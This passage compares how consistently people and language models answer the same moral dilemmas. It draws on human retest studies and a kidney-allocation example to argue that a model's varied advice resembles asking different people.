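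People change their answers at rates broadly similar to some of those measured when language models are re-run, but the comparison is rough. People can remember an earlier answer and repeat it, which makes them look more stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between the first two rounds, and Boerstler and colleagues rearranged the patients and their features, but neither study could rule out that participants remembered their answers. Separate runs of a model share no memory. But a person's mood and circumstances can change in a week, while a model receives the same prompt each time. The human studies also used different dilemmas from the language model tests, and harder dilemmas produce more changed answers.

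People also rarely advise thousands of others. If 10,000 people in Maria's position each asked a different friend, they would probably get a mixture of advice. On one hard kidney question, the volunteers' answers split 53% to 47%, so answers from two different people would differ about half the time. Two answers from the same person differed 19% of the time. If a model recommends reporting in 60% of its answers, two users would get different advice about as often as if they had asked two different people, even though they asked the same model.
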